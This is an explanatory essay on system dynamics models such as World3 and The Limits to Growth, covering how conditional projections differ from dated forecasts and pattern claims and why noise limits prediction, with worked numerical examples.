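# Structural models and dated forecasts: what long-run system models claim and how to judge them

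## What a system dynamics model contains

System dynamics is a method of simulating a system through its stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded it in the 1950s to study companies, and he and his colleagues later applied it to cities, the US economy and the whole world. Its best-known product is World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). In that book, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and colleagues concluded that population and industry, if left to grow, would stop growing within a century and most probably collapse. Builders of such models say the models explain a pattern over time, such as growth followed by collapse, and not what happens in a given year, but critics have often judged them by specific dates.

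The central idea of system dynamics is that structure produces behaviour patterns. A model's structure is the set of stocks, flows, decision rules and feedback loops it contains, as distinct from the numbers it produces. A behaviour pattern, also called a "behaviour mode", is the shape of a variable over time, such as exponential growth or oscillation.

### Stocks, flows and loops

Take a herd of goats on a fenced hillside. The number of goats is a stock, a quantity that builds up or drains away and that one could count at any instant. Births and deaths per year are flows, the rates at which the stock fills and empties. A stock changes only through its flows, so the bookkeeping is simple:

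stock at the next step = stock now + length of the step × (inflow − outflow)

A feedback loop exists where a stock affects its own flows. More goats bear more kids, which makes the herd larger still. This is a reinforcing loop ("positive" in older texts), and it amplifies any change. A larger herd also has more deaths each year, which leaves fewer goats. This is a balancing loop (or "negative" loop), and it counteracts change. Whether the herd grows or shrinks depends on which loop dominates, meaning which has the stronger effect at the time.

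Donella Meadows works through the human case in *Thinking in Systems* (2009). In 2007 the world had 6.6 billion people, with about 21 births and 9 deaths a year per 1,000 people. If those rates held, the population would grow by 1.2 percent a year and more than double within 60 years. If deaths rose to 30 per 1,000, the same two loops would produce a slow decline. The birth and death rates are parameters, which are constants in the model's equations, and changing one of them can change which loop dominates.

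A system dynamics model also contains delays and nonlinear relationships. A delay is a lag between a cause and its effect. For example, a newborn goat adds nothing to the birth rate until it matures. In a nonlinear relationship, the effect is not proportional to the cause. An extra armful of hay may save a starving goat but does almost nothing for a fat one. Similarly, *The Limits to Growth* explains that in World3 a little more food adds a lot to people's life expectancy where food is scarce, but little or nothing where it is plentiful.

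### The common patterns

Suppose grass is plentiful, and for every 100 goats there are 30 births and 10 deaths a year. A herd of 100 grows by a fifth each year, to 120, then 144, then 173, and each increase is larger than the last. This exponential growth is typical of a reinforcing loop with little to oppose it.

Now suppose births equal deaths, and the owner, who wants 200 goats, buys half of the shortfall each year. The herd grows from 100 to 150, then 175, then 188, approaching 200 more slowly each year. A balancing loop on its own makes a quantity approach its goal in this way.

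Now the dealer takes two years to deliver, sales also take two years, and the owner forgets the animals already on order. The herd stays at 100 for a year, reaches 200 in the third year, climbs to 225 in the fourth, and is back below 200 by the eighth before it settles. If delivery takes four years, the swings grow instead of dying away. The goal and the owner's rule are the same as before. A delay inside a balancing loop is enough to produce oscillation. *System Dynamics* (Sterman, 2002) explains that this happens because decision makers go on correcting long after they have done enough.

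The lecture slides *Structure and Behavior of Dynamic Systems* (2020) treat these three as the basic patterns and derive the more complex ones from nonlinear interaction among the loops. S-shaped growth is the simplest of those. As the herd fills the hillside, each goat gets less grass, births fall and deaths rise. A standard way to write this is

yearly growth = r × H × (1 − H/K)

where H is the herd, r is its growth rate when grass is abundant, and K is the carrying capacity, the number of goats the hillside can support. While H is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As H nears K the bracket shrinks towards zero and the herd eases up to its limit. Dominance has shifted from the reinforcing loop to the balancing one.

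The herd levels off smoothly at K only if it responds to scarcity at once. If it responds late, it overshoots K and dies back, perhaps with some oscillation on the way. If the surplus goats graze the grass down to the roots and the soil washes away, K itself falls, and the herd drops well below the number that the hillside could once have fed. This is called overshoot and collapse, and *The Limits to Growth* points out that it has happened to real deer and goats where they had no natural enemies.

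### A factory that made its own cycles

System dynamics began with a problem at General Electric. Forrester recalled in *The beginning of system dynamics* that managers there could not understand why their household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and then, a few years later, laid off half their staff. He was not entirely convinced by the obvious explanation, the business cycle. He asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, then simulated them by hand in a notebook, with columns for inventories, employees and orders. He worked out each week's hiring from the previous week's figures and the company's own rules. Those rules could make employment rise and fall even when incoming orders stayed constant.

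People readily reproduce the effect in the Beer Distribution Game, a board game Sterman describes. Each player runs one stage of a supply chain, with one customer and one supplier. The rules take fifteen minutes to learn, yet players create large fluctuations in production and inventory, at an average cost ten times the optimum.

If a decision rule causes the problem, a modeler can try another rule in the simulation and see whether the problem goes away. The purpose of the method was to compare policies in this way. In *Urban Dynamics*, for example, Forrester compared the main American urban policies and concluded that building low-cost housing did the most harm, because it drew in people who needed jobs while taking up land that employers might have used.

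### World3

In June 1970 Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a private network concerned with global problems, and sketched a model of the world on the flight home. The Club then sponsored a larger study at MIT under his former student Dennis Meadows, whose team built World3. Brian Hayes, who translated the program line by line for "Computation and the Human Predicament" (*American Scientist*, 2012), lists five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. The sectors affect one another in many ways. Industrial capital makes tractors and fertilizer, which raise food output, and food affects the death rate. Industry also uses up resources and gives off pollution, which shortens lives and harms crops.

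The program has about 150 equations, of which only 12 describe stocks and 21 describe flows. The rest are "auxiliary" equations, which carry information from one part of the model to another and contain most of its complexity. The equations for stocks and flows have to balance like a set of accounts, whereas an auxiliary equation can take almost any form. Life expectancy, for instance, depends on nutrition, health services, pollution and crowding. The modellers chose to multiply the four effects rather than add them, and confined the result to between 20 and 80 years. Hayes counts more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values in the model, all of which had to come from knowledge of the real world, and critics have disputed many of them.

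World3 is also highly aggregated. It has a single world population with average characteristics, not divided into nations. One generalized resource represents every ore and fuel, and one class of pollutant represents long-lived substances such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides. The model leaves out trade, migration, politics, wars and epidemics.

Each World3 run starts in 1900 and ends in 2100. Modellers call a variable endogenous if the model's equations produce it, and exogenous if someone supplies it. In World3, population, births, deaths, capital, food, pollution and the remaining resources are endogenous. The starting values are exogenous, as are the original size of the resource stock, the curves that link one variable to another, and any policy the modeller switches on in a chosen year. Desired family size can be either. It normally responds to industrial output per person, after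 a delay that may last a generation or two, but a modeller can fix it at two children.

Technology is mostly exogenous in World3. The team found no sensible way to make it a single variable, so they represented each invention by changing the numbers it would affect, usually from 1975 onwards. High-yield grain was an exception, because they had built it into the original equations. World3 can therefore be used to trace the effects of recycling or birth control once adopted, but not to predict whether anyone will adopt them.

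### How the resource runs down

The resource stock has no inflow, so it can only fall. This hurts the economy in the model because extracting what is left takes more and more effort. According to *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008), extraction takes 5 percent of industrial capital until nearly half of the original stock is gone, because the modelling team assumed that better technology would make up for poorer ores until then. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60 percent when a quarter of the stock remains. The team based this curve on evidence such as the cost of exploring for oil in the United States.

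At the 5 percent level, 95 of every 100 units of capital are free to make other things. At the 60 percent level only 40 are, so the same capital yields about 42 percent of what it did before. New investment has to come out of that reduced output, while old machinery keeps wearing out. Once investment falls below depreciation, the capital stock shrinks, and the reinforcing loop that built up industry runs in reverse.

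Resources become scarce suddenly when their use grows exponentially. The standard run assumes that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grew by 4 percent a year from then on, the stock would fall from half to a quarter of its 1900 level in about nine years.

### Three runs

A scenario is a set of assumptions given to a model and the run they produce. *The Limits to Growth* contains twelve scenarios, and Turner picked three that span the range of technological and social responses in the book.

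| | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource stock | 250 years' supply at 1970 use | Twice as large | As in the standard run |
| Resource use per unit of industrial output | Historical pattern | One quarter of the 1970 level | One quarter of the 1970 level |
| Pollution per unit of output | Historical pattern | One quarter of the 1970 level | One quarter of the 1970 level |
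| Farming | Historical pattern | Average yields double | More capital for food and soil care |
| Births | Historical pattern | Perfect birth control | Perfect birth control; couples want two children |
| Industrial growth | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Output per person stays near its 1975 level |
| Outcome | Collapse around the middle of the 21st century | Collapse late in the 21st century | Population and output level off |

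The standard run keeps the relationships of 1900 to 1970 unchanged. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, when about 95 percent of the resource stock remains. Industry grows until extraction costs so much that too little is left for investment. Industry then declines, and so do farms and hospitals, which by then depend on it for fertilizer, fuel and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while, because of delays in its age structure, until shortages of food and health care push up the death rate.

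The team built up to the comprehensive technology run in *The Limits to Growth* by lifting one limit at a time. When they doubled the resources, pollution stopped growth. When they then cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, the model world ran short of farmland. Doubling the yield of the land let industry grow to four times its size, which cancelled the pollution controls. The comprehensive run combined all these remedies and added perfect birth control. Population held steady for a time and average income came close to the American level of 1970, but eroded land, depleted resources and a second rise in pollution together ended growth.

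The policies in the stabilized world act directly on the reinforcing loops. In a stricter version, the team had set births equal to deaths from 1975 and investment equal to depreciation from 1990, which they admitted was unrealistic. The version in the table relies on couples wanting two children. Births still exceed deaths for decades because so many people are young when the policy starts, so population levels off higher than in the strict version. Each person therefore has less, though still more than the world average of the early 1970s. Resources still decline slowly. The team also ran the same policies starting in 2000 instead of 1975. In those 25 years, the model world used up about as much of its resources as it had from 1975 to 2100 with the earlier start.

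## Event forecasts, conditional projections and behaviour patterns

Two of the three World3 runs end in collapse, at different times, and the third does not collapse, so at least two must be wrong if read as forecasts. The modellers published them together because each shows the consequences of different assumptions. Whether such a run has failed depends on what the modellers claimed for it.

### Kinds of claim

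An event forecast is a claim that a specified thing will happen by a specified date. For the herd of 100 goats that grows by a fifth each year, "There will be 173 goats here three years from today" is a point forecast, which gives one value for one date. A count on that day will show whether it is true. Even 172 goats would make it false, so forecasters usually add a margin, such as "within 5 percent".

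"There is a 70 percent chance that the herd will pass 150 within three years" is a probability forecast. A single outcome cannot show that it was wrong, because the forecaster also gave a 30 percent chance that the herd would not pass 150. Judging such probabilities takes many forecasts. If a forecaster says "70 percent" a hundred times and the predicted events happen only 40 times, the probabilities were too high.

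A conditional projection states what a model produces under specified inputs and policies: "If the owner sells no animals and brings in no hay, the herd will reach 173 in three years." Read as a claim about the model, this is arithmetic, and only a calculation error could make it false. It can also be read as a claim about the actual goats, which would be false if the owner kept to both conditions and the herd still fell short of 173. If the owner sells half the herd in the second year, the outcome can't show whether this second claim was right.

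Modellers sometimes publish projections whose conditions they expect to fail. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of *The Limits to Growth*, extended the growth rates of the 1960s to 2000 and got a national product per person of $11,000 in the United States and $23,200 in Japan. It stated that these values would almost certainly not come true. It argued that anyone who rejects the figures must expect some growth rate to change, and should specify which one, by how much and when.

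A conditional projection can also look more exact than it is. In *Computer Modeling*, Donella Meadows describes a model whose user must supply a country's future population growth, its economic growth and the resources needed per unit of production. The program then calculates how many nine-year-olds there will be in 1985. Its demographic arithmetic is correct, but the answer is only as accurate as the user's guesses. Meadows calls this "deceptive rigorousness".

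A scenario is neither true nor false until someone makes a claim about it. Saying that it follows from the assumptions makes it a conditional projection, and saying that it is where we are heading makes it a forecast. Saying only that it could happen is a much weaker claim, and a critic would have to show that the scenario is impossible to refute it.

A pattern claim gives the shape that a variable will follow but not the date, such as "Goats with no natural enemies will outgrow this hillside and die back." This claim is false if the herd levels off smoothly. But while the herd is still growing, an observer cannot tell whether the claim is wrong or merely early, so a pattern claim without a time limit may never face a decisive test. Its terms must also be clear, because readers who understand them differently can judge the same century very differently. According to the Club of Rome's *Data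 check on the world model that forecast global collapse*, "collapse" in the World3 scenarios meant that later generations would be significantly worse off, not that humankind would cease to exist.

### Three scales

Claims about the future differ in at least three separate ways: how precise the date is, how much must be true for the claim to apply, and how aggregated the variable is. A single scale from dated forecasts to behaviour patterns therefore cannot capture all these differences.

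| Claim | Date | What has to hold | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| There will be a solar eclipse on a given day | To the minute | Nothing disturbs the earth or the moon | One event |
| This person will die | Within about a century | Nothing | One person |
| A country will have so many nine-year-olds in 1985 | One year | The growth rates that the user supplied | One age group |
| The world will have about 7 billion people in 2000 | One year | No sharp rise in death rates | Everyone |
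| Industry and population will collapse, as in the standard run | A few decades | The relationships of 1900 to 1970 | All industry and everyone |

A claim's place on one scale does not determine its place on the others. The count of nine-year-olds has an exact date and many conditions. "This person will die" has a vague date and no conditions, and concerns a single individual. The collapse in the standard run is vague, conditional and aggregated, which is probably why people confuse the three properties.

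Aggregation also hides differences among countries and resources. A world total can keep rising while several countries collapse, and the reverse is also possible. *The Limits to Growth* acknowledges that questions of detail "cannot be answered" with World3 because the model contains so little detail. Each ore or fuel would follow the general pattern of the resource curve at its own level and rate.

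The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, used a different scheme in *Major Global Modeling Studies* (1982). It distinguished unconditional forecasts, which it thought might properly be called predictions, from "conditional or probabilistic" forecasts, which give what is more or less likely under stated assumptions. It also described exploratory forecasts, which examine a wide range of developments with less concern for plausibility, and normative forecasts, which identify what should happen and how to bring it about. World3's runs fall into more than one of these categories. The standard run is conditional, but the stabilized world is normative, because the team started from the outcome they wanted and worked back to policies that would produce it.

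The phrase "conditional or probabilistic" joins two things that are better kept apart. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow attaches a probability and no condition. The goat projection attaches conditions and no probability. To get from a conditional projection to an event forecast, one needs both:

P(event by the date) = P(conditions hold) × P(event by the date if they hold) + P(conditions fail) × P(event by the date if they fail)

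Suppose the herd has an 80 percent chance of passing 150 if the owner sells no goats and a 10 percent chance otherwise, and the owner is equally likely to do either. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45 percent. A modeller who publishes only the conditional projection addresses one of the three numbers needed for this calculation. The World3 team gave no probability that the relationships of 1900 to 1970 would persist, and they wrote the book hoping that people would change them.

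### What the World3 team claimed

*The Limits to Growth* aims to identify which behaviour mode would be most characteristic of the world as it reached its limits: smooth levelling off, oscillation, or overshoot and collapse. It describes this as prediction "only in the most limited sense of the word". It presents its graphs as indications of the system's "behavioral tendencies only", not as exact predictions for any particular year.

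They illustrated this with a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can predict that it will slow down, reverse direction and fall faster and faster until it hits the ground, and that it will not go into orbit or loop three times on the way. Predicting how high it will rise, or exactly where and when it will land, requires precise information about the ball, the altitude, the wind and the force of the throw. They wrote that predicting the world's population in 1993 to within a few percent would likewise require a far more complicated model and better data than anyone had. They also said they could not forecast Brazil's national product or the world's food production for 2015.

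The technical report on World3, published in 1974, has a similar statement of purpose. *Major Global Modeling Studies* quotes its aims as determining which behaviour mode is most characteristic of population and material output "under different conditions", and identifying policies that may lead to a stable mode. The Office of Technology Assessment also quoted a critic who found the broad conclusions unsurprising because the modellers had assumed that limits exist and that the world would eventually reach them. For the critic, the only question left was "when and how". If the critic is right, the model could have added only an answer to that question, which the modellers disclaimed.

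Donella Meadows extended this position to her whole field in *The Unavoidable A Priori* (1976). She wrote that system dynamicists care whether a system is growing, declining, oscillating or in equilibrium, and are generally unconcerned with the values of variables in specific years. In her view, the precision a model needs depends on the stage of the decision. When people are first trying to understand a problem, numerical precision is unnecessary and probably out of reach. It matters somewhat more when they choose between broad policies, such as family planning or health care. Once they have chosen family planning and have to set budgets and train staff, they need detailed and accurate models, and she thought methods other than system dynamics usually served better at that stage.

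The method also directs attention away from the events that determine when something happens. Meadows's example is the energy problem of the 1970s, which a system dynamicist would explain by shrinking reserves, prices kept too low and rising material expectations, rather than by the Arab oil embargo or bad weather. Those slow causes may well be more important, but anyone forecasting an oil shortage in the winter of 1973 needed to know about the embargo.

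The disclaimer "behavioral tendencies only" applies to the computer graphs in *The Limits to Growth*, but the book also contains dated statements. The team concluded that the world would reach its limits within the next hundred years if present trends continued. They wrote that if demand kept growing exponentially, most important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly a century later, however optimistic the assumptions about new discoveries, recycling or technology. They also expected about 7 billion people by 2000. Readers who took the book for a set of forecasts had some excuse, and even the Club of Rome later used the phrase "forecast global collapse" about World3 in an article title.

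### Hayek and Popper on prediction

The economist Friedrich Hayek defended a similar distinction from a very different political position. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, he argued that the physical sciences advanced quickly where a few variables determine the outcome, or where statistics can stand in for facts about individual elements. A physicist can work out the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. In a market, the outcome also depends on how individuals are connected and what each of them knows, and no observer can collect all of that information. Economists are therefore limited to what Hayek called "mere pattern predictions". They can describe the conditions under which supply will match demand, but cannot calculate the prices that will result.

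He too used a ball as his example. Suppose a few people of about equal skill are playing a game. Someone who knew everything about their attention, hearts, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict who will win. Nobody knows all that, but a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognize which one they are playing and what kinds of moves to expect.

The two examples differ on whether anyone could collect enough data for an exact forecast. The World3 team treated the missing date as a practical problem, since with more information one could calculate where the ball will land. Hayek thought the information would always be incomplete, because the facts that determine the outcome are scattered among millions of people. He called pattern predictions a second best, but insisted that they can be false. His own theory of unemployment gave no figures for wages, but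 he said it would be refuted if wages rose generally, with a constant money supply, and no unemployment followed.

But in the same lecture, Hayek complained of the enormous publicity for *The Limits to Growth* and the media's silence about the "devastating" criticism it had received from experts, and he left the details to the economists he cited. His general argument also counts against World3's single average population, because he held that averages cannot replace particular facts where the connections between individuals matter. Meadows, by contrast, said modellers have to believe that people are predictable "in the aggregate and on the average". They disagreed about whether the behaviour pattern itself can be known, and that disagreement remains even when a projection gives no dates.

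In a 1948 lecture reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), the philosopher of science Karl Popper distinguished conditional predictions from unconditional prophecies. He argued that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. For example, water will boil if the kettle is heated enough, and a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the state controls prices and nobody punishes offenders. A scientist can make an unconditional prediction only after establishing that the conditions are met, as when a doctor diagnoses scarlet fever and then predicts a rash.

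Over long periods this rarely works. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is well isolated and repeats the same motions. Popper thought modern society was nothing like that, and that Marx and others who foretold its course had mistaken trends for laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he used population growth to show that a trend which has lasted for centuries may change within a decade.

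World3's projections can meet Popper's standard as long as its users state them as conditional. "If the relationships of 1900 to 1970 persist, industry will overshoot and collapse" has the form of an ordinary scientific prediction, whether or not it is correct. To drop the condition and predict simply that industry will collapse, someone would have to show that those relationships will last for several more generations.

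### Four hard cases

The team's claim about the next hundred years combines a behaviour pattern with a deadline. It assumes that growth trends "continue unchanged", but trends that literally did so would never reach a limit. The condition must therefore mean that the relationships behind the growth stay the same, as in the standard run. On that reading, the claim is false if the relationships persist and the world has still not reached its limits in 2072. The deadline has some basis in the mathematics, since exponential growth uses up even a large reserve quickly. In the team's simulation of chromium, doubling the known reserves lengthened the period of economic use only from 125 years to 145. A modeller who understands the pattern can therefore offer a rough date as well. The date alone would be a poor test, though, because population might stop growing before 2072 for a reason other than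 the one in the standard run, such as couples wanting fewer children.

Seismologists also have to separate a long-run rate from a date. Suppose a fault produces a large earthquake once every 150 years on average, at random intervals. No one can predict the day or even the decade of the next one from this rate. But the rate does imply a probability for any given period, so a seismologist who declines to name a date can still make a dated forecast. For example, the probability of at least one large earthquake in the next 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/150), or about 18 percent. Observations could also refute the rate. If it were correct, the chance of three or more large earthquakes within 50 years would be only about 1 in 200.

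Defenders of long-run models find climate and weather the most natural comparison. Weather forecasters start from the measured state of the atmosphere, and their errors usually grow so large within about two weeks that the seasonal average is as good a guide. Climate is the statistics of weather, by convention over 30 years, and depends much more on things like sunlight and greenhouse gases than on today's winds. A climatologist can be very confident that Madrid's Julys will be drier than its Novembers, but cannot say whether it will rain there on 3 July 2050. Projections of global warming are also conditional on a path of future emissions.

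Climate shows that a pattern can be predictable when individual events are not. The comparison supports World3 less than it seems to, because a climate average summarises thousands of days and the seasons can be checked every year. General Electric's swings in employment, which Forrester traced to the company's own hiring rules, resemble climate in this respect because there are several cycles to compare with the model. The world's industrial peak, if it comes, will happen only once, so it is itself an event and will have a date even if the modeller doesn't supply one.

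A structural model can forecast the number of pensioners at a given date with hardly any conditions, because the delay between birth and old age fixes most of the answer in advance. Everyone who will be 65 or older in 2050 was born by 1985, so their number depends only on deaths and migration from now on, and death rates usually change slowly. Suppose a country has a million 41-year-olds, of whom 12 percent are expected to die before 65. Even if deaths ran a third higher than expected, 840,000 would reach 65 instead of 880,000, a difference of less than 5 percent. The same stocks and flows give a much less certain figure for nine-year-olds in 2050, because their parents have yet to decide whether to have them.

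The World3 team reasoned this way in *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, concluding that population could not level off before 2000 because most of that year's prospective parents were already alive. Population did keep growing, but their figure of around 7 billion for 2000 was too high. The world had about 6.1 billion people that year and reached 7 billion in about 2011. The age structure had fixed the number of potential parents but not how many children they would have, and birth rates fell faster than the figure allowed for.

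### A difference of degree

All four cases suggest that pattern claims and event forecasts are both predictions and differ only in degree. Adding a deadline to a pattern claim makes it an event forecast, a rate gives a probability for a chosen period, and a long enough delay in a model's structure can yield a number for a particular year.

A claim about a model differs in kind from a claim about the world. Mathematics determines what World3 produces from a given set of inputs, so nothing that happens in 2030 or 2072 can refute a modeller who reports only that output. The modeller makes a claim about the world only by adding that the real economy has the same structure, though the claim's date may be imprecise and its conditions many.

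Hayek seems to have taken a similar view. Scheall reports in *Lesser degrees of explanation* that Hayek thought explanation in the sciences of complex phenomena was always a matter of degree. Hayek counted cybernetics, one of the fields from which Forrester built system dynamics, among those sciences. Scheall also notes that Hayek regarded explanation and prediction as two aspects of the same thing. If so, builders who claim that World3's structure explains overshoot are also claiming that people should expect overshoot wherever that structure persists.

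## Why a date is harder to know than a pattern

Someone who knows a system's structure may still be unable to predict when the system will do something, for two reasons. Random events can push a repeating cycle off schedule, even if the model of it is perfect. The date of a one-time event, such as the exhaustion of a mine, depends on quantities that nobody knows well, even if chance plays no part. Both arguments are sound up to a point, and a few calculations show where that point lies.

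### Two identical models

Forrester made the argument about random events in Appendix K of *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). Radzicki (2004) describes and repeats his experiment in *Expectation Formation and Parameter Estimation in Uncertain Dynamical Systems*. Forrester took a model of a production and distribution chain that oscillated when small random disturbances acted on it. He treated this model as the real world and an exact copy of it as the forecaster's model. The copy had the right equations, parameters and starting values, which no actual forecaster has. The two runs still drifted apart when he changed only the sequence of random numbers, drawing the new one from the same distribution with the same mean and variance.

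Radzicki used a model of firms that hire and fire workers to keep their inventories and order backlogs at desired levels. He judged a perfect copy of the model to be "of no use" for predicting labour or inventory.

Forrester used "noise" to mean the part of people's decisions for which a modeller has "no satisfactory causal hypothesis". A model may contain a manager's hiring rule but not the rumour that made the manager put off hiring for a month. The delay has lasting effects because having fewer workers leaves inventories lower, and the manager later reacts to the lower inventories.

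A system's natural period is the time it takes to complete one cycle. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, reports Forrester's conclusion that nobody can predict the value of a variable in a social system at a given moment more than a quarter of that period ahead. Sterman calls such prediction "impossible in principle", even for someone who has a perfect model and knows the statistical character of the noise but not its actual values. For a business cycle with four years between peaks, the limit would be one year.

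### A 40-month cycle

Take a factory whose workforce swings around its normal level with a period of 40 months. Let x(t) be the number of workers above or below normal in month t, and suppose that

x(t) = 2r cos(w) × x(t−1) − r² × x(t−2) + noise

Here w is 9 degrees, a full circle divided by 40, and r is 0.95. Without the noise, x behaves like the height of the tip of a clock hand that turns 9 degrees and shrinks by 5 percent each month. The wave dies away, and after a full cycle of 40 months its swings are only 13 percent of their original size. The noise keeps the wave going by adding or removing a few workers at random each month. *A Heisenberg Bound for Stationary Time Series* (Blankmeyer, 1996) describes models of this family as damped cycles that random shocks keep in motion.

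A forecaster who knows the equation and the workforce up to now can do no better than set all future noise to zero, its average value. Each shock that then arrives causes an error, which grows before it fades. One worker hired at random leaves the workforce 4.2 workers larger seven months later, because the equation continues the upward movement as well as the higher level. In general, j months after a one-worker shock, its effect is

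ψ(j) = r^j × sin((j+1)w) / sin(w)

Statisticians usually measure errors by their variance, the average of the squared error. If the monthly shocks are independent and have variance s², the variance of the error in a forecast h months ahead is

s² × [ψ(0)² + ψ(1)² + … + ψ(h−1)²]

This comes to 120.7 s² for 10 months and 173.8 s² for 20 months.

These figures need something to compare them with. A person who ignored all recent data and always guessed the normal level would have an error variance equal to the total variance of x. Blankmeyer gives the formula for it:

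total variance = s² × (1 − a₂) / [(1 − a₂ − a₁)(1 − a₂ + a₁)(1 + a₂)]

where a₁ = 2r cos(w) = 1.8766 and a₂ = −r² = −0.9025. The result is 199.4 s². So even with a perfect model, the forecast error reaches about 61 percent of the total variance after 10 months and 87 percent after 20.

Suppose the workforce typically differs from its normal level by 100 workers and is now 100 above it. The best forecast for 20 months from now, half a cycle ahead, is 36 below normal, with a typical error of 93. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the chance that the workforce will be below normal then is only 65 percent.

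The example supports a quarter of a period as a rule of thumb, but the error grows without any sudden change at that point. It is 18 percent of the total variance after 5 months and 98 percent after 40. A forecast 10 months ahead still has a typical error 22 percent smaller than always guessing the normal level would give.

Forecasts also don't get worse at a steady pace. Barlas, Josic and colleagues studied simple noisy models with three kinds of oscillation and found long intervals in which forecasts lose no predictive power. Similarly, in the factory, the error share climbs from 18 to 61 percent between months 5 and 10, but only from 86.7 to 87.4 percent between months 17 and 22. A shock's effect on the workforce passes through zero after 19 months, so forecasting slightly further ahead around then adds almost no error.

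Forrester's experiment makes forecasting look harder than it is because his copy had its own noise, which added random swings unrelated to those in the "real world". The gap between two such runs has twice the variance of the best forecast's error. In the factory example, from the ninth month on, a noisy copy predicts less accurately than assuming the normal level, while the best forecast is never less accurate than that assumption. Nine months is close to a quarter of the period, but this may be a coincidence. If r were 0.99, the noisy copy would beat the normal level until month 33.

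### What remains predictable

If many factories followed this equation, each with its own noise, their peaks would fall in different months, but their waves would have a similar average length. In his address *Economic Theory for the New Millennium*, Forrester (2003) said that runs of his model of the economy with different noise likewise have the same character but different values at any given time. He regarded actual economic history as one of many that the same structure could have produced, so he saw no reason why a general model should reproduce it point by point.

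An analyst can recover the period of a cycle from a noisy simulation run. Eberlein and Wang (1983), in *Validation of Oscillatory Behavior Modes Using Spectral Analysis*, added noise to the hiring and firing rate in a small model of inventory and workforce. They calculated the power spectrum of the model's production, which measures how strongly a series oscillates at each frequency. The spectrum peaks at the frequency where the system oscillates most. A modeller can compare this peak with the one in real data without matching the dates of booms or slumps.

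The analyst recovers only an average, though, and individual cycles may be much longer or shorter. Sunspots, for example, have a cycle of about 11 years. *Autoregressive Models*, a textbook chapter, fits a regular wave plus noise to the yearly sunspot numbers. The fit is poor because the length of the cycle varies and some swings, such as the one around 1960, are far too high for a single regular wave. In 1927 the statistician Udny Yule dealt with this by building the noise into the cycle itself, using an equation of the same form as the factory's. In his model a random disturbance changes the timing of later peaks, whereas noise added to a regular wave obscures the cycle without changing its timing.

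Knowing the pattern is useful even if the dates stay unknown, because it lets managers compare policies. Suppose the factory's managers adopt a steadier hiring rule, which lowers r from 0.95 to 0.90. The total variance then falls from 199.4 s² to 82.6 s², so the typical swing shrinks by 36 percent. Forrester thought such comparisons were the best use of a system dynamics model.

He also had a practical reason for avoiding dated forecasts. Because stocks change slowly, the near future is fairly predictable, but a decision made today has little effect on it. By the time the decision takes effect, noise has made the forecast unreliable.

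In the factory example, we know the period only because the example gives it. A real observer has to estimate it from past cycles, and the noise that makes the next peak hard to date also makes the period hard to estimate. Forrester's own "long wave" is an example. He pointed to major depressions around the 1830s, the 1890s and the 1930s, and his model of the economy produced similar ones about 50 years apart. By 2003, about 70 years had passed since the Great Depression. He explained the delay with simulations in which easy credit, introduced a decade before the expected peak, postponed the downturn by two decades or more.

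He may have been right, but three depressions are very little evidence for estimating the length of a cycle. And if policy can stretch a 50-year cycle to 70 years, it is hard to tell a late wave from no wave at all. The pattern in this case is therefore not much more certain than the date, and most economists, as he acknowledged, deny that the long wave exists.

### Why clocks are predictable

In the same address, Forrester pointed out that a clock pendulum and a hiring cycle share a basic structure, two stocks in a single balancing loop. Depending on its parameters, the loop takes a second or several years to swing. People predict pendulums far more than a quarter of a swing ahead, so the loop itself can't be the reason for his limit, which applied only to social systems. The reason must be something that distinguishes those systems from clocks.

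One such difference is damping. The table applies the factory's equation with three values of r, keeping the period at 40 months.

| r | Share of a swing left after one cycle | Error after ¼ cycle | After ½ cycle | After 1 cycle | After 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13% | 61% | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 19% | 33% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 96% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 55% |

The errors are again shares of the total variance. After any whole number of half-cycles, the share is exactly 1 − r^(2h), where h is the number of months. With the weakest damping, a forecast ten cycles (33 years) ahead is more accurate by this measure than a ten-month forecast for the original factory.

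The amount of noise makes no difference to this table because noise keeps these oscillations going. Halving the size of the shocks would halve both the typical swing and the typical forecast error. Noise does matter when a system sustains its own oscillation, as a clock driven by a spring or falling weight does. Suppose cycles average 40 months and their lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of one month. The timing error grows with the square root of the number of cycles, so after 25 cycles, or more than 80 years, it is typically only five months. If the standard deviation is ten months, the error after one cycle is typically ten months, or a quarter of a cycle.

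An outside rhythm can keep a cycle's timing from drifting. A toy shop's sales peak every December, even after an unusual year, because the calendar resets the cycle.

To predict many cycles ahead, the forecaster also needs an accurate period. If the true period is 42 months and the forecaster believes it is 40, the error grows by two months each cycle. After five cycles, the forecast is off by ten months, or about a quarter of a cycle.

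Research on natural systems also suggests that no single fraction of a cycle's period is a general limit on prediction. *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) analyses noisy linear oscillators as a competition between rotation, which carries the cycle forward, and diffusion, the scattering caused by noise. It applies this analysis to the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a pattern of wind and rain that travels around the tropics every month or two. Two separate estimates show that the oscillation became more predictable over the last century. A wider review, *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), finds that stability, chaos and delayed responses affect predictability differently across systems, and favours methods tailored to each system over a uniform measure.

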